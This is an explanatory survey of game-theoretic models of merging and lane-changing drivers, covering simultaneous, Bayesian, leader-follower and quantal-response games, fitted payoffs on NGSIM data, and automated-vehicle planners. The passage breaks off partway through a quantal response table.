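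## Simultaneous games of merging and lane changing

A model meant to reproduce recorded traffic needs payoffs that match what drivers did and a way to choose an equilibrium when the game has more than one. Researchers who model merging as a simultaneous game have worked mostly on the payoffs.

### Kita's merging game

In Kita's 1999 model, the merging driver either merges or stays in the acceleration lane, and the through driver either gives way or doesn't. According to Kang and Rakha, Kita used time to collision as the main payoff and assumed that both cars keep a constant speed during the merge. A single measurement of the cars' positions and speeds is then enough to calculate the payoffs. But the constant-speed assumption also means that a through driver can give way only by changing lanes, not by slowing down.

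Kita fitted the model to videotaped merges. An earlier conference version, *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* (Kita, 1997), describes a game with mixed strategies, so its output is a probability for each action. This suits traffic data, in which drivers facing similar gaps do different things. However, mixed equilibria have the awkward property that each driver's probability of going depends on the other driver's payoffs.

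Kang and Rakha object that Kita's model assumes that drivers have perfect information, while real drivers know only what they can see. The most important assumption here is complete information, which means that each player knows the other's payoffs. Ji and Levinson point out that most lane-changing games assume this.

Kita then turned to measuring payoffs. Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama (2002), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Merging-Giveway Interaction*, proposed a joint estimation model. Their *Players' Payoff Estimation Model in Game Situation* (2003) described the general task and compared it to discrete choice modelling, in which an analyst infers what people value from what they choose. For example, if commuters pay £2 more for a train that saves 20 minutes, the analyst learns something about how much they value their time.

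Inferring payoffs is harder in a game than in a choice like the commuter's, where the analyst can look up the train's price and duration. The value of merging depends on how likely the through driver is to yield. That likelihood depends on the through driver's payoffs, which the analyst is also trying to estimate, so the analyst has to estimate both drivers' payoffs together.

### Estimating payoffs and equilibria together

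Liu, Xin and colleagues dealt with this circularity in 2007 by nesting one calculation inside another. According to Kang and Rakha, the merging driver in their model wants to spend as little time in the acceleration lane as safety allows, and the through driver wants to change speed as little as possible. Kang and Rakha doubt the merging driver's aim, because field studies found that merging drivers also use the acceleration lane to match the speed of the main traffic.

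The two-level method outlasted the payoffs. Kang and Rakha use it in the following form:

1. For each recorded encounter, note the cars' positions and speeds and label the action each driver took.
2. Pick trial values for the weights in the payoff formulas.
3. At the lower level, fill in the payoff table for each encounter and solve it for an equilibrium. The solution gives a probability p for the merging driver's recorded action and q for the through driver's.
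4. At the upper level, add up 1 − pq over all encounters. An encounter adds 0 to this error if the equilibrium predicts the recorded pair of actions with certainty, and 1 if it rules the pair out.
5. Adjust the weights, solve every game again and continue until the total error stops falling.

Liu and colleagues used least squares at the upper level. At the lower level they wrote the equilibrium as a linear complementarity problem, which is a set of conditions that a computer can solve directly. Let pᵢ be the probability of a player's action i, uᵢ its expected payoff and v the highest expected payoff available to that player. The conditions are

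pᵢ ≥ 0, v − uᵢ ≥ 0 and pᵢ(v − uᵢ) = 0 for every action i.

The last condition means that a player uses an action only if no other action is better. In the merge/yield equilibrium of the merging example, waiting would earn the merging driver 0 instead of 3, so v − uᵢ is 3 for waiting and the probability of waiting must be 0. In the mixed equilibrium, merging and waiting both earn the driver 3/14, so v − uᵢ is 0 for both and both can have positive probability.

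Pure equilibria change in jumps as the weights vary, which makes the weights hard to estimate in practice. A small change in a weight usually leaves every best response unchanged, so the error stays the same. When a best response does change, the error jumps. A search over the weights can easily stop at a poor solution, or find very different sets of weights that fit about equally well.

### A driver of unknown type

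A through driver who sees an indicator flashing in the next lane can't tell whether the other driver must change lanes or merely wants to, so complete information is a poor assumption. Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar dropped it in their 2015 model of mandatory and discretionary lane changes among vehicles that can exchange data. According to Kang and Rakha, the model uses the Harsanyi transformation from the theory of Bayesian games.

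In a Bayesian game, each player has a type that determines their payoffs. Players know their own type but have only probabilities for the other player's. In 1967, Harsanyi proposed adding an opening move that draws the types at random, after which each player learns only their own. This makes the players' uncertainty part of the rules, so the ordinary Nash equilibrium applies. A strategy specifies an action for each type the player might be.

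Suppose that in the merging example, a fraction m of the merging drivers have run out of road and will merge whatever the through driver does. The others have the original payoffs and can wait. Let P be the overall probability that a merging driver merges. As in the original game, the through driver does better by yielding when P is above 3/14, or about 21%.

If m is 30%, P is above that threshold even if every driver who could wait does so. The through driver, who cannot tell which drivers could wait, therefore yields to everyone. Drivers who could wait then merge as well, because merging in front of a driver who yields is worth 3 and waiting is worth 0. This is the only equilibrium, although the original game had three.

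If m is 10%, the game again has two pure equilibria. In one, everybody merges and the through driver yields. In the other, the through driver keeps speed and only the drivers who have run out of road merge. One encounter in ten then ends in the −10 outcome because the through driver can't recognise a driver who has no choice.

A message between the vehicles could prevent those conflicts. In *A game theory-based approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, Ali, Zheng and colleagues (2019) modelled mandatory changes in a connected environment, where drivers receive real-time information about the traffic around them. But information helps only if drivers can trust it. When m is 30%, a driver who could wait has a reason to exaggerate, because he gains from being mistaken for one who can't. A measured position and a known ramp length are therefore probably more useful to the through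 driver than a stated intention.

The modeller also needs a value for m. The thesis *Application of Game Theory to Interactive Lane Change Decision Making* describes an automated car that learns about surrounding drivers using a statistical model trained on recordings of everyday driving. The car feeds the result into a game of incomplete information, so it can treat a pushy driver differently from a hesitant one.

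### Predicting merges on a Los Angeles freeway

Kang and Rakha fitted their merging games to NGSIM recordings. *Game Theoretical Approach to Model Decision Making for Merging Maneuvers* (2017) presents the first version, in which the through driver yields or blocks while the merging driver decides whether to accept the gap. It correctly predicted 84% of decisions in data not used for fitting. *Modeling Driver Merging Behavior* (2018) lets the drivers reconsider as conditions change, and its model had an accuracy above 75%. The 2017 version had the drivers decide only once, at the start of the encounter, so its higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make it the better model.

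The 2020 version is the six-outcome game described earlier. The merging driver's payoff for each outcome is a constant plus a weighted safety score, with an extra term for how much ramp remains if the driver changes lanes. The through driver's payoff depends only on safety, and both payoffs also include a random error. Because each outcome has its own constant and weights, the model has 26 parameters to estimate.

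The recordings cover 45 minutes of traffic on US Highway 101 on a June morning in 2005. Kang and Rakha fitted the model to 685 observations from the first 30 minutes and tested it on 819 from the last 15. The rate δ sets the weight of each new half second relative to the one before.

| Version | Correct in fitting data | Correct in test data |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs from the 2018 model, no memory | 74.5% | 75.8% |
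| New payoffs, no memory | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| New payoffs, memory with δ = 0.6 | 82.9% | 80.5% |
| New payoffs, memory with δ = 1.0 | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| New payoffs, memory with δ = 1.4 | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| New payoffs, memory with δ = 1.6 | 85.4% | 86.5% |

The new payoffs improved accuracy by 12 percentage points, far more than any choice of δ did. The similar results in the two columns suggest that the model's accuracy is not just due to overfitting, although both data sets come from the same ramp on the same morning.

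The 88% accuracy is harder to judge. Kang and Rakha describe their data as unbalanced, because merging and through drivers usually cooperate and contested merges are rare. If most observations showed a lane change and a yield, always predicting that pair would also give high accuracy, and that accuracy is the baseline for judging the 88%.

The labels also add some uncertainty. Kang and Rakha inferred the merging driver's action from the gap that driver chose, and the through driver's action from the spacing between the two cars. They then reviewed the labels and changed those that did not seem to reflect the drivers' intentions. A through driver who closes a gap without noticing the merging car could easily be labeled as blocking.

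The fitted model responds sensibly to speed and distance in most situations. Kang and Rakha set the main traffic's speed at 80 km/h and placed the merging car 10 metres ahead of the through car, near the start of the ramp. If the merging car was at least 10 km/h slower, the merging driver waited and the through driver blocked. If it was at most 7 km/h slower, the merging driver changed lanes and the through driver yielded. With 20 metres between the cars, the merging driver changed lanes and the through driver yielded even when the merging car was 20 km/h slower.

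### Choosing among sampled trajectories

The actions in these games are broad manoeuvres, whereas *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (Nour, Sarkar and Zaki, 2026) makes each action a complete six-second path. The game takes place at a motorway lane closure, where every vehicle in the closed lane must move over. The players are a merging vehicle and the nearest vehicle behind it in the target lane.

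The planner samples paths for each vehicle that correspond to manoeuvres such as proceeding, waiting and merging. It calculates both vehicles' payoffs for every pair of paths and looks for a Nash equilibrium in the resulting table. The vehicles follow the chosen paths for two seconds, and then the planner solves a new game. It repeats this process until the merging vehicle reaches the centre of the target lane.

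Each vehicle's payoff is

U = 10(0.5 · safety + 0.2 · progress + 0.3 · traffic),

where all three terms lie between 0 and 1. Safety rises with the smallest distance between the two paths, up to a threshold. Progress is the logarithm of the distance travelled, also capped, so extra speed brings less and less benefit. The traffic term is there to discourage sudden braking.

This formula only gives collision avoidance the largest weight, though Nour and colleagues describe it as the primary constraint. A pair of paths that collide gets 0 for safety but can still score 5 if the other two terms are at their maximum, the same score as a perfectly safe pair with no progress and the worst traffic score. Physical limits may keep such extremes from occurring together, but the formula doesn't rule out a collision as a strict constraint would.

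Nour and colleagues tested the planner in a traffic simulation of the M50 motorway in Dublin, with one lane closed for a kilometre. They ran ten pairs of simulations for each of two kinds of automated vehicle and counted sideways near misses.

| Simulated vehicles | Conflicts per minute, standard model | Conflicts per minute, game | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly automated (Level 2) | 525.5 | 342.9 | 0.005 |
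| Highly automated (Level 4) | 288.4 | 286.1 | 0.82 |

The game reduced conflicts by 35% among the Level 2 vehicles and made practically no difference among the Level 4 vehicles. One likely reason is that the Level 4 vehicles already made room for each other, since their standard lane-changing model had a cooperation setting of 1 instead of 0.5. The two kinds of vehicle also followed other cars differently, so the simulation can't isolate the effect of the cooperation setting.

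The planner generates a path for each vehicle in the pair. If both vehicles follow the same solution, it settles which of them goes first. A human driver going straight can't see that solution and may expect a different one. Mixed traffic will therefore be a harder test of the method, which Nour and colleagues leave to future work.

### What picks the equilibrium

Suppose a camera records 100 encounters with the same payoffs as the merging example. The merging driver goes first in 60 of them and the through driver in 40. The payoffs allow both outcomes, so a model needs a selection rule to predict which one occurs.

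With the same payoffs, the model's accuracy ranges from about 17% to 90%, depending on the rule used to select an equilibrium. Under the mixed equilibrium, each recorded outcome has a probability of 3/14 × 11/14, or about 17%, so the model predicts about 17 of the 100 encounters correctly on average. If the rule is that the merging driver always goes first, it predicts 60 correctly. If the rule is that the driver who is ahead goes first, and this happens in 90 encounters, it predicts those 90 correctly.

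A bad rule can also distort the payoffs. Suppose the modeller uses the mixed equilibrium and uses the two-level method to fit only the payoff for a contested merge, which is the same for both drivers. The recorded outcomes are most likely when this payoff is −2. Each driver then goes with probability 1/2, and each recorded outcome has a probability of 25%. Although the drivers in the recordings never collided, the fitted model makes them appear to fear a contested merge only a fifth as much as they do, and it predicts a contested merge in a quarter of encounters.

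Kang and Rakha's rule for games without a pure equilibrium is to use a mixed one and draw the drivers' actions at random from its probabilities. They give no rule for games with several pure equilibria, so the prediction in those games depends on which equilibrium their solver returns. Both kinds of game occur with their published weights.

In this example, a through driver is travelling at 80 km/h and a merging car at 72 km/h. The merging car's front is 10 metres ahead of the through car's, and the next car in the target lane is 30 metres ahead of the merging car and also travelling at 80 km/h. All cars are 4.8 metres long, and enough ramp is left that the ramp term is zero. The table gives the payoffs calculated from the weights for the version without memory and the version with δ = 1.4, with the merging driver's payoff first. Each game is treated on its own, and the random errors are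 set to zero. The table omits overtaking because it is always much worse for the merging driver.

| | No memory: through driver yields | No memory: through driver blocks | δ = 1.4: through driver yields | δ = 1.4: through driver blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver changes lanes** | 7.5, 3.9 | 1.3, 0.4 | 4.6, 5.3 | 2.6, −0.5 |
| **Merging driver waits** | 2.2, −34.7 | 11.5, 34.0 | 7.8, −29.2 | −0.2, 8.9 |

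The game has two pure equilibria with the first set of weights, (change lanes, yield) and (wait, block), but none with the second. Under the second set, the merging driver prefers to wait if the through driver yields (7.8 against 4.6) and to change lanes if the through driver blocks (2.6 against −0.2). The through driver prefers to yield to a driver who changes lanes and to block one who waits, so whichever pair of actions they choose, one driver would do better by switching.

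In the mixed equilibrium for the second set, the merging driver changes lanes with probability 87% and the through driver blocks with probability 54%. The most likely outcome, at 47%, is that both do so. This agrees with Kang and Rakha's analysis, which finds competition between the drivers when the merging car is between 7 and 10 km/h slower. They interpret it as a realistic conflict in which neither driver wants to give in. But it may instead reflect a flaw in the estimated payoffs, which imply that the merging driver wants to enter a gap only when someone is closing it. Few real drivers would want that. The data include so few contested merges that the weights for these cases are probably not very reliable.

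The two versions of the model predict 88% and 87% of the test observations correctly, but they represent this encounter as two different games. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the payoffs are right. Kang and Rakha compared different payoffs and values of δ but not different selection rules, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 88% is due to the solver's selection rule.

Recorded choices can't establish which equilibrium both drivers prefer, so they can't justify selecting an equilibrium on that basis. In the version without memory, both drivers appear to prefer wait/block, which gives the merging driver 11.5 instead of 7.5 and the through driver 34.0 instead of 3.9. However, finding an equilibrium only requires comparing the merging driver's payoffs within a column, that is, for a given action of the through driver. If we add 20 to both of the merging driver's payoffs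 in the "yields" column, the best responses and the model's predictions stay the same, but the merging driver now appears to prefer going first, with 27.5 against 11.5.

Other models also need a rule for games with several equilibria or none. *A Game Theory-Based Approach for Modeling Freeway On-Ramp Merging and Yielding Behavior* (2022) applies the two-level method to drone video and looks for pure equilibria, which leaves open what to predict when a game has none. *Risk Field Enhanced Game Theoretic Model* solves a discretionary lane-change game again at every time step, so its answer could switch between steps if the game has two equilibria. Nour and colleagues state no rule for either case, and a table of closely spaced trajectories may well contain several equilibria.

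Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate games between firms deciding whether to enter a market. Some choose one equilibrium in advance, for example by assuming that the historically dominant firm decides first. Others estimate the probability of each equilibrium along with the payoffs. Driving researchers could also estimate these probabilities and let them depend on who is ahead, who is faster and how much ramp is left. They could then test whether including the payoffs improves on a forecast based on those three quantities alone. The simulator experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, where a head start often determined who went first, suggests that such a forecast would be hard to improve on.

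## Leader-follower games of merging and lane changing

Fixing the order of moves is one way to select an equilibrium in a merging game. The driver who moves first, called the leader, commits to an action. The follower sees it and chooses the best response. A leader who can predict this response chooses the action that gives them the best outcome, which produces a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Let L(x, y) be the leader's payoff and F(x, y) the follower's when the leader plays x and the follower plays y. The follower's best response to x is the action y*(x) that maximises F(x, y). The leader chooses the x* that maximises L(x, y*(x)), and the equilibrium is the pair x* and y*(x*). With a short list of actions, a computer can find it by trying them all:

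1. Take one of the leader's actions.
2. Find the follower's best response to it.
3. Note the leader's payoff from that pair of actions.
4. Repeat for the leader's other actions and choose the one with the highest payoff.

In the merging example, whichever driver leads gets 3 and the follower gets 1. Suppose the merging driver leads. If the leader merges, the through driver yields, since yielding gives the through driver 1 and keeping speed gives −10, and the leader gets 3. If the leader waits, the through driver keeps speed and the leader gets 1, so the leader merges. If the through driver leads instead, keeping speed makes the merging driver wait and gives the through driver 3, while yielding gives 1, so the through driver keeps speed.

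These are the same two pure Nash equilibria as before. The order of moves only determines which one occurs, so the modeller has to decide who leads. In many models, the driver who wants to change lanes leads.

*HCOMC* (2025), a control scheme for motorway merging, makes the driver in front the leader, on the grounds that this driver meets the traffic situation earlier and the car behind rarely restricts their choice. Li and colleagues instead assigned the lead by right of way. Drivers can disagree about who leads, and if both act as leader in the merging example, each gets a payoff of −10.

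If the follower has a single best response to each of the leader's actions, the leader does at least as well as in any pure Nash equilibrium, because it could commit to its own action from that equilibrium. Hang and colleagues report that the leader-follower version cut the decision cost of their normal-style automated car by over 20% compared with the Nash version, but part of that reduction probably comes from making that car the leader.

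### When the follower is indifferent

A follower may have two equally good responses. Suppose the through driver is driving a heavy lorry that is hard to slow, and values yielding to a merge and not yielding at 1 each. The merging driver still gets 3 if the through driver yields and −10 if they don't.

Under the optimistic rule, an indifferent follower does what suits the leader, so merging is worth 3 and the merging driver goes. Under the pessimistic rule, the follower does what is worst for the leader, so merging is worth −10 and the merging driver waits and gets 1. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes a compromise in which the follower cooperates with probability θ. Merging is then worth 13θ − 10, which is better than waiting only if θ is above 11/13, or about 85%.

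According to the same source, most work on such two-level problems uses the optimistic rule. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) points out that the pessimistic rule requires a harder calculation, in which the leader maximises the worst result among the follower's best responses. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the optimistic rule in a driving controller.

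A theorem by von Stengel and Zamir, cited in *Pure or Unstable* (2026), provides a theoretical defence of this. For most payoffs, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does equally well under either rule, because the leader can shift the probabilities slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the desired response. But a driver can hardly commit to merging with 99% probability, let alone show the other driver that figure.

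Near ties are also dangerous. If the lorry driver values yielding at 1.01 instead of 1, both rules recommend merging, even though the driver prefers yielding by only 0.01. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), the leader prepares for any response that gives the follower a payoff within δ of the best available. With the original payoffs, yielding to a merge is better by 11, so merging remains the right choice for any smaller δ. With the lorry, merging stops being the right choice at a δ of about 0.01. For an automated car, this seems a better safety test than a rule for exact ties.

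### A driver who leads two others

*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) applies the leader-follower game to human drivers on a ramp. It builds on their model of discretionary lane changes in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, which is the easier paper to start with.

On a three-lane road, the driver considering a lane change is the leader, and the nearest driver behind in each neighbouring lane is a follower. The first follower responds to the leader but also acts as leader to the second follower. Each driver can go left, straight on or right, which gives 27 combinations. The model computes the second follower's best response to each pair of actions by the other two drivers, then the first follower's best response to each action by the leader, and then the leader's best action. Braking is not an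 option because a separate controller sets each car's speed.

The payoffs are distances in metres. A driver gets the clear distance ahead in the chosen lane, up to a limit set by visibility. A lane change adds

distance to the through driver − closing speed × T(q) − D,

where D is the space the manoeuvre needs. The parameter q runs from 0 for a completely cautious driver to 1 for a completely aggressive or inattentive one, with 0.5 as normal. T is how many seconds ahead the driver looks, and it shrinks as q rises.

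Suppose a driver has 40 metres clear ahead and would have 45 metres in the next lane. The through driver there is 25 metres behind and closing at 8 m/s, and D is 10 metres. The values of T are invented.

| Driver | T | Lane-change term | Payoff for changing | Payoff for staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 s | −9 | 36 | **40** |
| Normal | 2 s | −1 | **44** | 40 |
| Aggressive | 1 s | 7 | **52** | 40 |

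The parameter also affects perception. A cautious driver notices a car entering the lane when its front corner crosses the line, while an aggressive or inattentive driver notices only when its centre does. Yoo and Langari acknowledge that treating aggressiveness and inattention as one trait is a simplification. An aggressive driver may well see the gap closing and go anyway.

Two lanes that are both clear beyond the visibility limit look equally good, so exact ties are likely. The leader uses the pessimistic rule, and a driver goes straight when changing lanes would be equally good.

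Each driver solves a separate game as its leader, using personal assumptions about the other drivers' payoffs, so the others may not respond as predicted. This is realistic, but it means the drivers' actions need not form a Stackelberg equilibrium of any single game. Yoo and Langari leave that problem open.

In a simulated test, a car in the middle lane had more room ahead in the third lane, but a second car was approaching in that lane from 50 metres behind, travelling 30 km/h faster. With two normal drivers, the first car moved into the third lane, and the second then moved to the middle lane to get past. Two aggressive drivers made the same moves sooner and came much closer to a collision. When the first driver was aggressive and the second cautious, the second stayed behind at a safer distance. Two cautious drivers stayed in their lanes.

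### What crash records can test

Yoo and Langari compared this model with the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, a US project that recorded 82 crashes and 761 near crashes over about two million miles of driving. The simulation covered a 200-metre stretch of three-lane road with about six cars at a time. It used a collision index that rises to 1 when two cars' outlines overlap, which counted as a crash. An index above 0.5 counted as a near crash. Inattentive drivers had q = 0.75.

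| Simulated drivers | Crashes | Near crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1 | 12 |
| Inattentive | 2 | 26 |

Inattention roughly doubled the number of both crashes and near crashes in the simulation. Simulated near crashes outnumbered crashes by about 13 to 1, compared with about 9 to 1 in the recordings. The simulated rates per million vehicle miles were too high by a similar degree in each category.

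This supports the direction of the effect but little more. Three simulated crashes are too few to estimate a rate. The ratio of near crashes to crashes depends on the 0.5 threshold, and the modellers chose both that threshold and the value of q for inattention. The index also depends only on distance, although a one-metre gap is more dangerous at 120 km/h than in a traffic jam.

The comparison doesn't test the leader-follower structure. Drivers with a higher q don't look as far ahead and notice other cars later, so they should have more conflicts whatever game they play. A gap-acceptance model in which inattentive drivers accept smaller gaps would probably show the same pattern. Yoo and Langari describe their comparison as qualitative and call for simulator and test-track studies.

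### Several opponents on one ramp

A merging driver who doesn't like the gap beside the car can speed up and try for one further ahead, or slow down and merge behind the through driver. Either choice brings a new opponent, so Yoo and Langari run two kinds of game in parallel. The merging game uses the cars' current positions. If the solution is to stay on the ramp, the acceleration game predicts where all the cars would be after the merging driver speeds up or slows down, and evaluates a merge against whoever would then be the through driver. The model solves both games again at regular intervals.

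The penalty for staying on the ramp is D + v × T(q) − distance left, where v is the merging car's speed. At 20 m/s, with T(q) = 2 seconds and D = 10 metres, the penalty is 0 with 50 metres left and 30 with 20 metres left.

Oddly, the formula can make a cautious driver merge when an aggressive one would stay on the ramp. Suppose 60 metres of ramp remain, the through driver is 15 metres behind and closing at 3 m/s, and both lanes are equally clear ahead. With T = 3 seconds, a cautious driver has a cost of 4 for merging and 10 for staying, and merges. With T = 1 second, an aggressive driver has a cost of −2 for merging and −30 for staying, and stays. Looking less far ahead reduces the perceived risk of merging, but it reduces the perceived urgency of leaving the ramp even more. In the published simulations aggressive drivers merged earlier, so the headway terms or another part of the model presumably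 outweigh this effect.

In one of those simulations, the main traffic moved at 80 km/h and the merging car started at 70 km/h. The normal and aggressive drivers merged ahead of the nearest car in the main traffic. The cautious driver let two cars pass, merged behind them and then moved to the middle lane for more room. Because the other cars kept to preset speeds, the simulation shows the merging driver's choices but not the interaction between two players.

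Yoo and Langari then also gave the through driver a decision model and measured how much each merge disturbed traffic on the main road. The longitudinal disturbance is the through driver's loss of speed added up over time. For example, a driver who travels 5 m/s slower for 4 seconds covers 20 metres less. The lateral disturbance is how far the through driver moves sideways when changing lanes to make room.

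A cautious through driver lost the least speed when the merging driver was normal, and considerably more when the merging driver was very cautious or very aggressive. A normal through driver lost a moderate amount of speed in every case, but moved sideways more when the merging driver was at either extreme. An aggressive through driver lost little speed and either passed the merging car or changed lanes around it.

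So more caution on the ramp doesn't always reduce disruption. This fits the payoffs of the merging example, in which both drivers lose when both hold back. But the simulation measured only the first through driver, in fairly light traffic, so it doesn't show how far the slowing would spread upstream on a crowded road.

### Planning through the other driver's response

An automated car must choose a path and a speed profile as well as decide whether to merge. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) therefore treated whole trajectories as the actions of the game. They argued that the usual method, which predicts where other cars will go and then plans around them, makes an automated car defensive and hard for other drivers to understand. A human driver will often make room for a car that starts to move over.

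Their planner models a human driver as maximising a weighted sum of features such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars. The researchers estimated the weights from people's driving in a simulator by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards under which the recorded behaviour is close to optimal. For each candidate trajectory of the automated car, the planner predicts the human's best response and scores the two trajectories together. It repeatedly adjusts the candidate to improve the score, and it replans on a receding horizon.

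The adjustment accounts for how the human's response would change with the plan. Suppose the automated car chooses how sharply to cut in, h, and the human chooses how hard to brake, b. With invented payoffs, the car gets 2h − (h − b)², and the human gets −b² − (h − b)². The human's best response is b = h/2, so cutting in more sharply makes the human brake harder. A planner that treats b as fixed chooses h = b + 1. Together, these two responses give the Nash equilibrium, h = 2 and b = 1. A leader instead substitutes h/2 for b in its own payoff, maximises 2h − h²/4 and chooses h = 4.

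| | Cut-in h | Braking b | Car's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Car leads, human responds | 4 | 2 | 4 | −8 |
| Car leads, human doesn't brake | 4 | 0 | −8 | −16 |

As leader, the car cuts in twice as sharply because the human's braking will remove part of the danger. If the human isn't looking, the car's payoff falls to −8, whereas the gentler plan would have given it 0.

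Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner with ten licensed drivers in a simple driving simulator. In one condition, the automated car was rewarded only for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the other, it was also rewarded for affecting the human driver in a particular way. The car merged in front of the human to slow them down, straddled two lanes and left the third free to make them change lanes, and backed up slightly at a crossroads to let them go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation and had not been programmed.

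The participants' behaviour shifted significantly in the intended direction in all three tests, though in the first they slowed down less neatly than the simulated driver that matched the planner's model. The study is good evidence that an automated car can influence people in this way, but weaker evidence that they respond optimally to the car's plan, since almost anyone brakes for a car that pulls in front. Because the simulator posed no physical danger, the study also provides little evidence about whether drivers would tolerate such a car.

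The obvious risk is a driver who isn't paying attention. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had the car estimate the human's driving style during the encounter, for example by edging towards the next lane and watching the reaction. In tests with eight drivers, the car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for drivers playing a phone game. The car backed off from distracted drivers. The estimates were correctly higher for attentive drivers, but 34% is high for someone looking at a phone.

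### Right of way by assumption

Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting behaviour as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. Others think the assertiveness comes from the choice of game. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2019), in *ALGAMES*, criticise open-loop Stackelberg solutions, in which the leader commits to a whole trajectory at the start. If each driver's cost depends only on that driver's own trajectory and the two must not collide, the leader can ignore the collision constraint because the follower has to satisfy it. In their example, a slow car cuts in front of a fast one simply because it is the leader.

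The trajectory planner ALGAMES searches for a Nash equilibrium instead of a leader-follower one. This change doesn't by itself prevent the follower from having to make the whole adjustment. Suppose two cars would reach the conflict point together and need to be 2 seconds apart, and each driver's cost is the square of the change in their own arrival time. If the leader changes nothing and the follower arrives 2 seconds late, the costs are 0 and 4. This is a Nash equilibrium, as is every other way of dividing the 2 seconds between the drivers, because neither driver can reduce their own cost without causing a collision.

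The outcome depends on which equilibrium the planner finds. ALGAMES gives the collision constraint the same multiplier for both drivers. In this example, one driver then arrives a second early and the other a second late, and each incurs a penalty of 1. The equal multipliers explain why Le Cleac'h and colleagues see the cars share responsibility for avoiding a collision. An equal split is a sensible default between drivers with equal priority, but a through driver with the right of way may not agree to make half the adjustment.

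A practical advantage of ALGAMES is its speed. It solved a two-car merge in 38 milliseconds on average, and with three cars it could update its plan 69 times a second. In another test, a pedestrian who was not playing the game crossed more slowly than the planner predicted. The automated car slowed down and steered around the pedestrian because it kept replanning from the latest positions.

### Committing for half a second

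Frequent replanning doesn't correct every mistake, because a planner can start each new plan with the same wrong assumption about what the human knows. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object that open-loop leadership requires the human to see or predict the car's future trajectory, which is unrealistic beyond a very short horizon. They instead use a feedback solution, in which each player's action depends on the current positions and speeds. The automated car still leads, but at each step the human responds only to its current action, and both can choose a new action at the next step.

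Such a game is too large to solve with a full model of both cars, so Fisac and colleagues split the problem in two. The strategic game looks 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps. Its simpler version describes the scene by only three numbers, which are the distance between the cars, their difference in speed and the automated car's position across the road. That leaves about 74,000 possible states. The computer works backwards from the last step:

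1. For each state and each action of the automated car, calculate what each human response is worth to the human, including the value of the state it leads to.
2. Turn these values into probabilities with the logit rule.
3. Choose the automated car's action with the highest expected value, and store what the state is worth to each player.
4. Move back one step and repeat.

The tactical planner then computes the steering and acceleration for the next half second, using a detailed model of the car. It adds the strategic value of the state at the end of that half second to its score, so the car can accept a small loss now to reach a better position for the rest of the encounter, without planning all 5 seconds in detail.

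In simulation, a car with only the tactical planner passed a human-driven car but failed to merge in front of it, and in another test it broke off overtaking. Cars with both layers completed the manoeuvres. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to 2 seconds and tried several starting trajectories, but it still failed to overtake, so a longer horizon does not fully explain the two-layer cars' success. When the simulated human held a steady 24 m/s, the extended planner braked abruptly and stayed behind, because at every step it predicted that she would accelerate as hard as she could for the next second.

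They also tested the leader's calculation from the cut-in example, in which the planner counts on the human's response to each change in its plan. In the harder merge, adding this calculation to the tactical layer made the car move over before it had passed the human, and the two collided. The calculation made no difference in some other situations, so they left it out. Similarly, Lin and Tian note that another merging model with an automated leader works efficiently in simulation but needs a reliable model of how the follower responds.

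The argument for feedback is convincing about what the human can know, but it was tested only with simulated drivers in a few situations. Feedback also doesn't prevent a car from driving aggressively. Fisac and colleagues rewarded their car for being ahead of the human, and in the overtaking test it reached almost 40 m/s, about 5 m/s above its target speed. Another version, which allowed for the human changing lanes, closed up behind her to get her to move over. They point out that how aggressively the car drives depends on the objective its designer chooses.

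Whether the automated car overtakes also depends on how predictable the planner assumes the human driver to be. The car overtook when the precision of the logit rule was set at 1, but stayed behind when the precision was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver was more likely to do something that would cause a collision.

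## Drivers who make errors or reason only a few steps ahead

A Nash equilibrium assumes that each driver knows exactly how likely each of the other driver's actions is and always chooses the best response, however small its advantage. In the merging example, if the merging driver thinks there is a 21% chance that the through driver will keep speed, merging is better than waiting by 0.06, so the driver must always merge. At 22%, merging is worse by 0.08, so the driver must always wait. No driver can estimate another driver's behavior precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

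In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), drivers know how likely each of the other driver's actions is, but they sometimes choose the worse action themselves. In level-k models, drivers can be wrong about what the other will do, because each assumes that the other reasons fewer steps ahead.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. In its usual logit form, each driver chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λu), where λ is the driver's precision and u is the action's expected payoff. This payoff depends on the other driver's actual choice probabilities, so each driver allows for the other's errors. As λ grows, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium. Formally, a QRE is an equilibrium of a Bayesian game in which each driver's payoffs include a private random term. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected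 Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses the logit formula for left turns.

In the merging example, if the other driver goes with probability p, going is worth 3 − 14p more than holding back. If both drivers have the same λ and go with the same probability, that probability must satisfy

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ(3 − 14p))).

| λ | Each driver goes | Both go | Uneven solutions (one driver goes, other goes) |
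|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | none |
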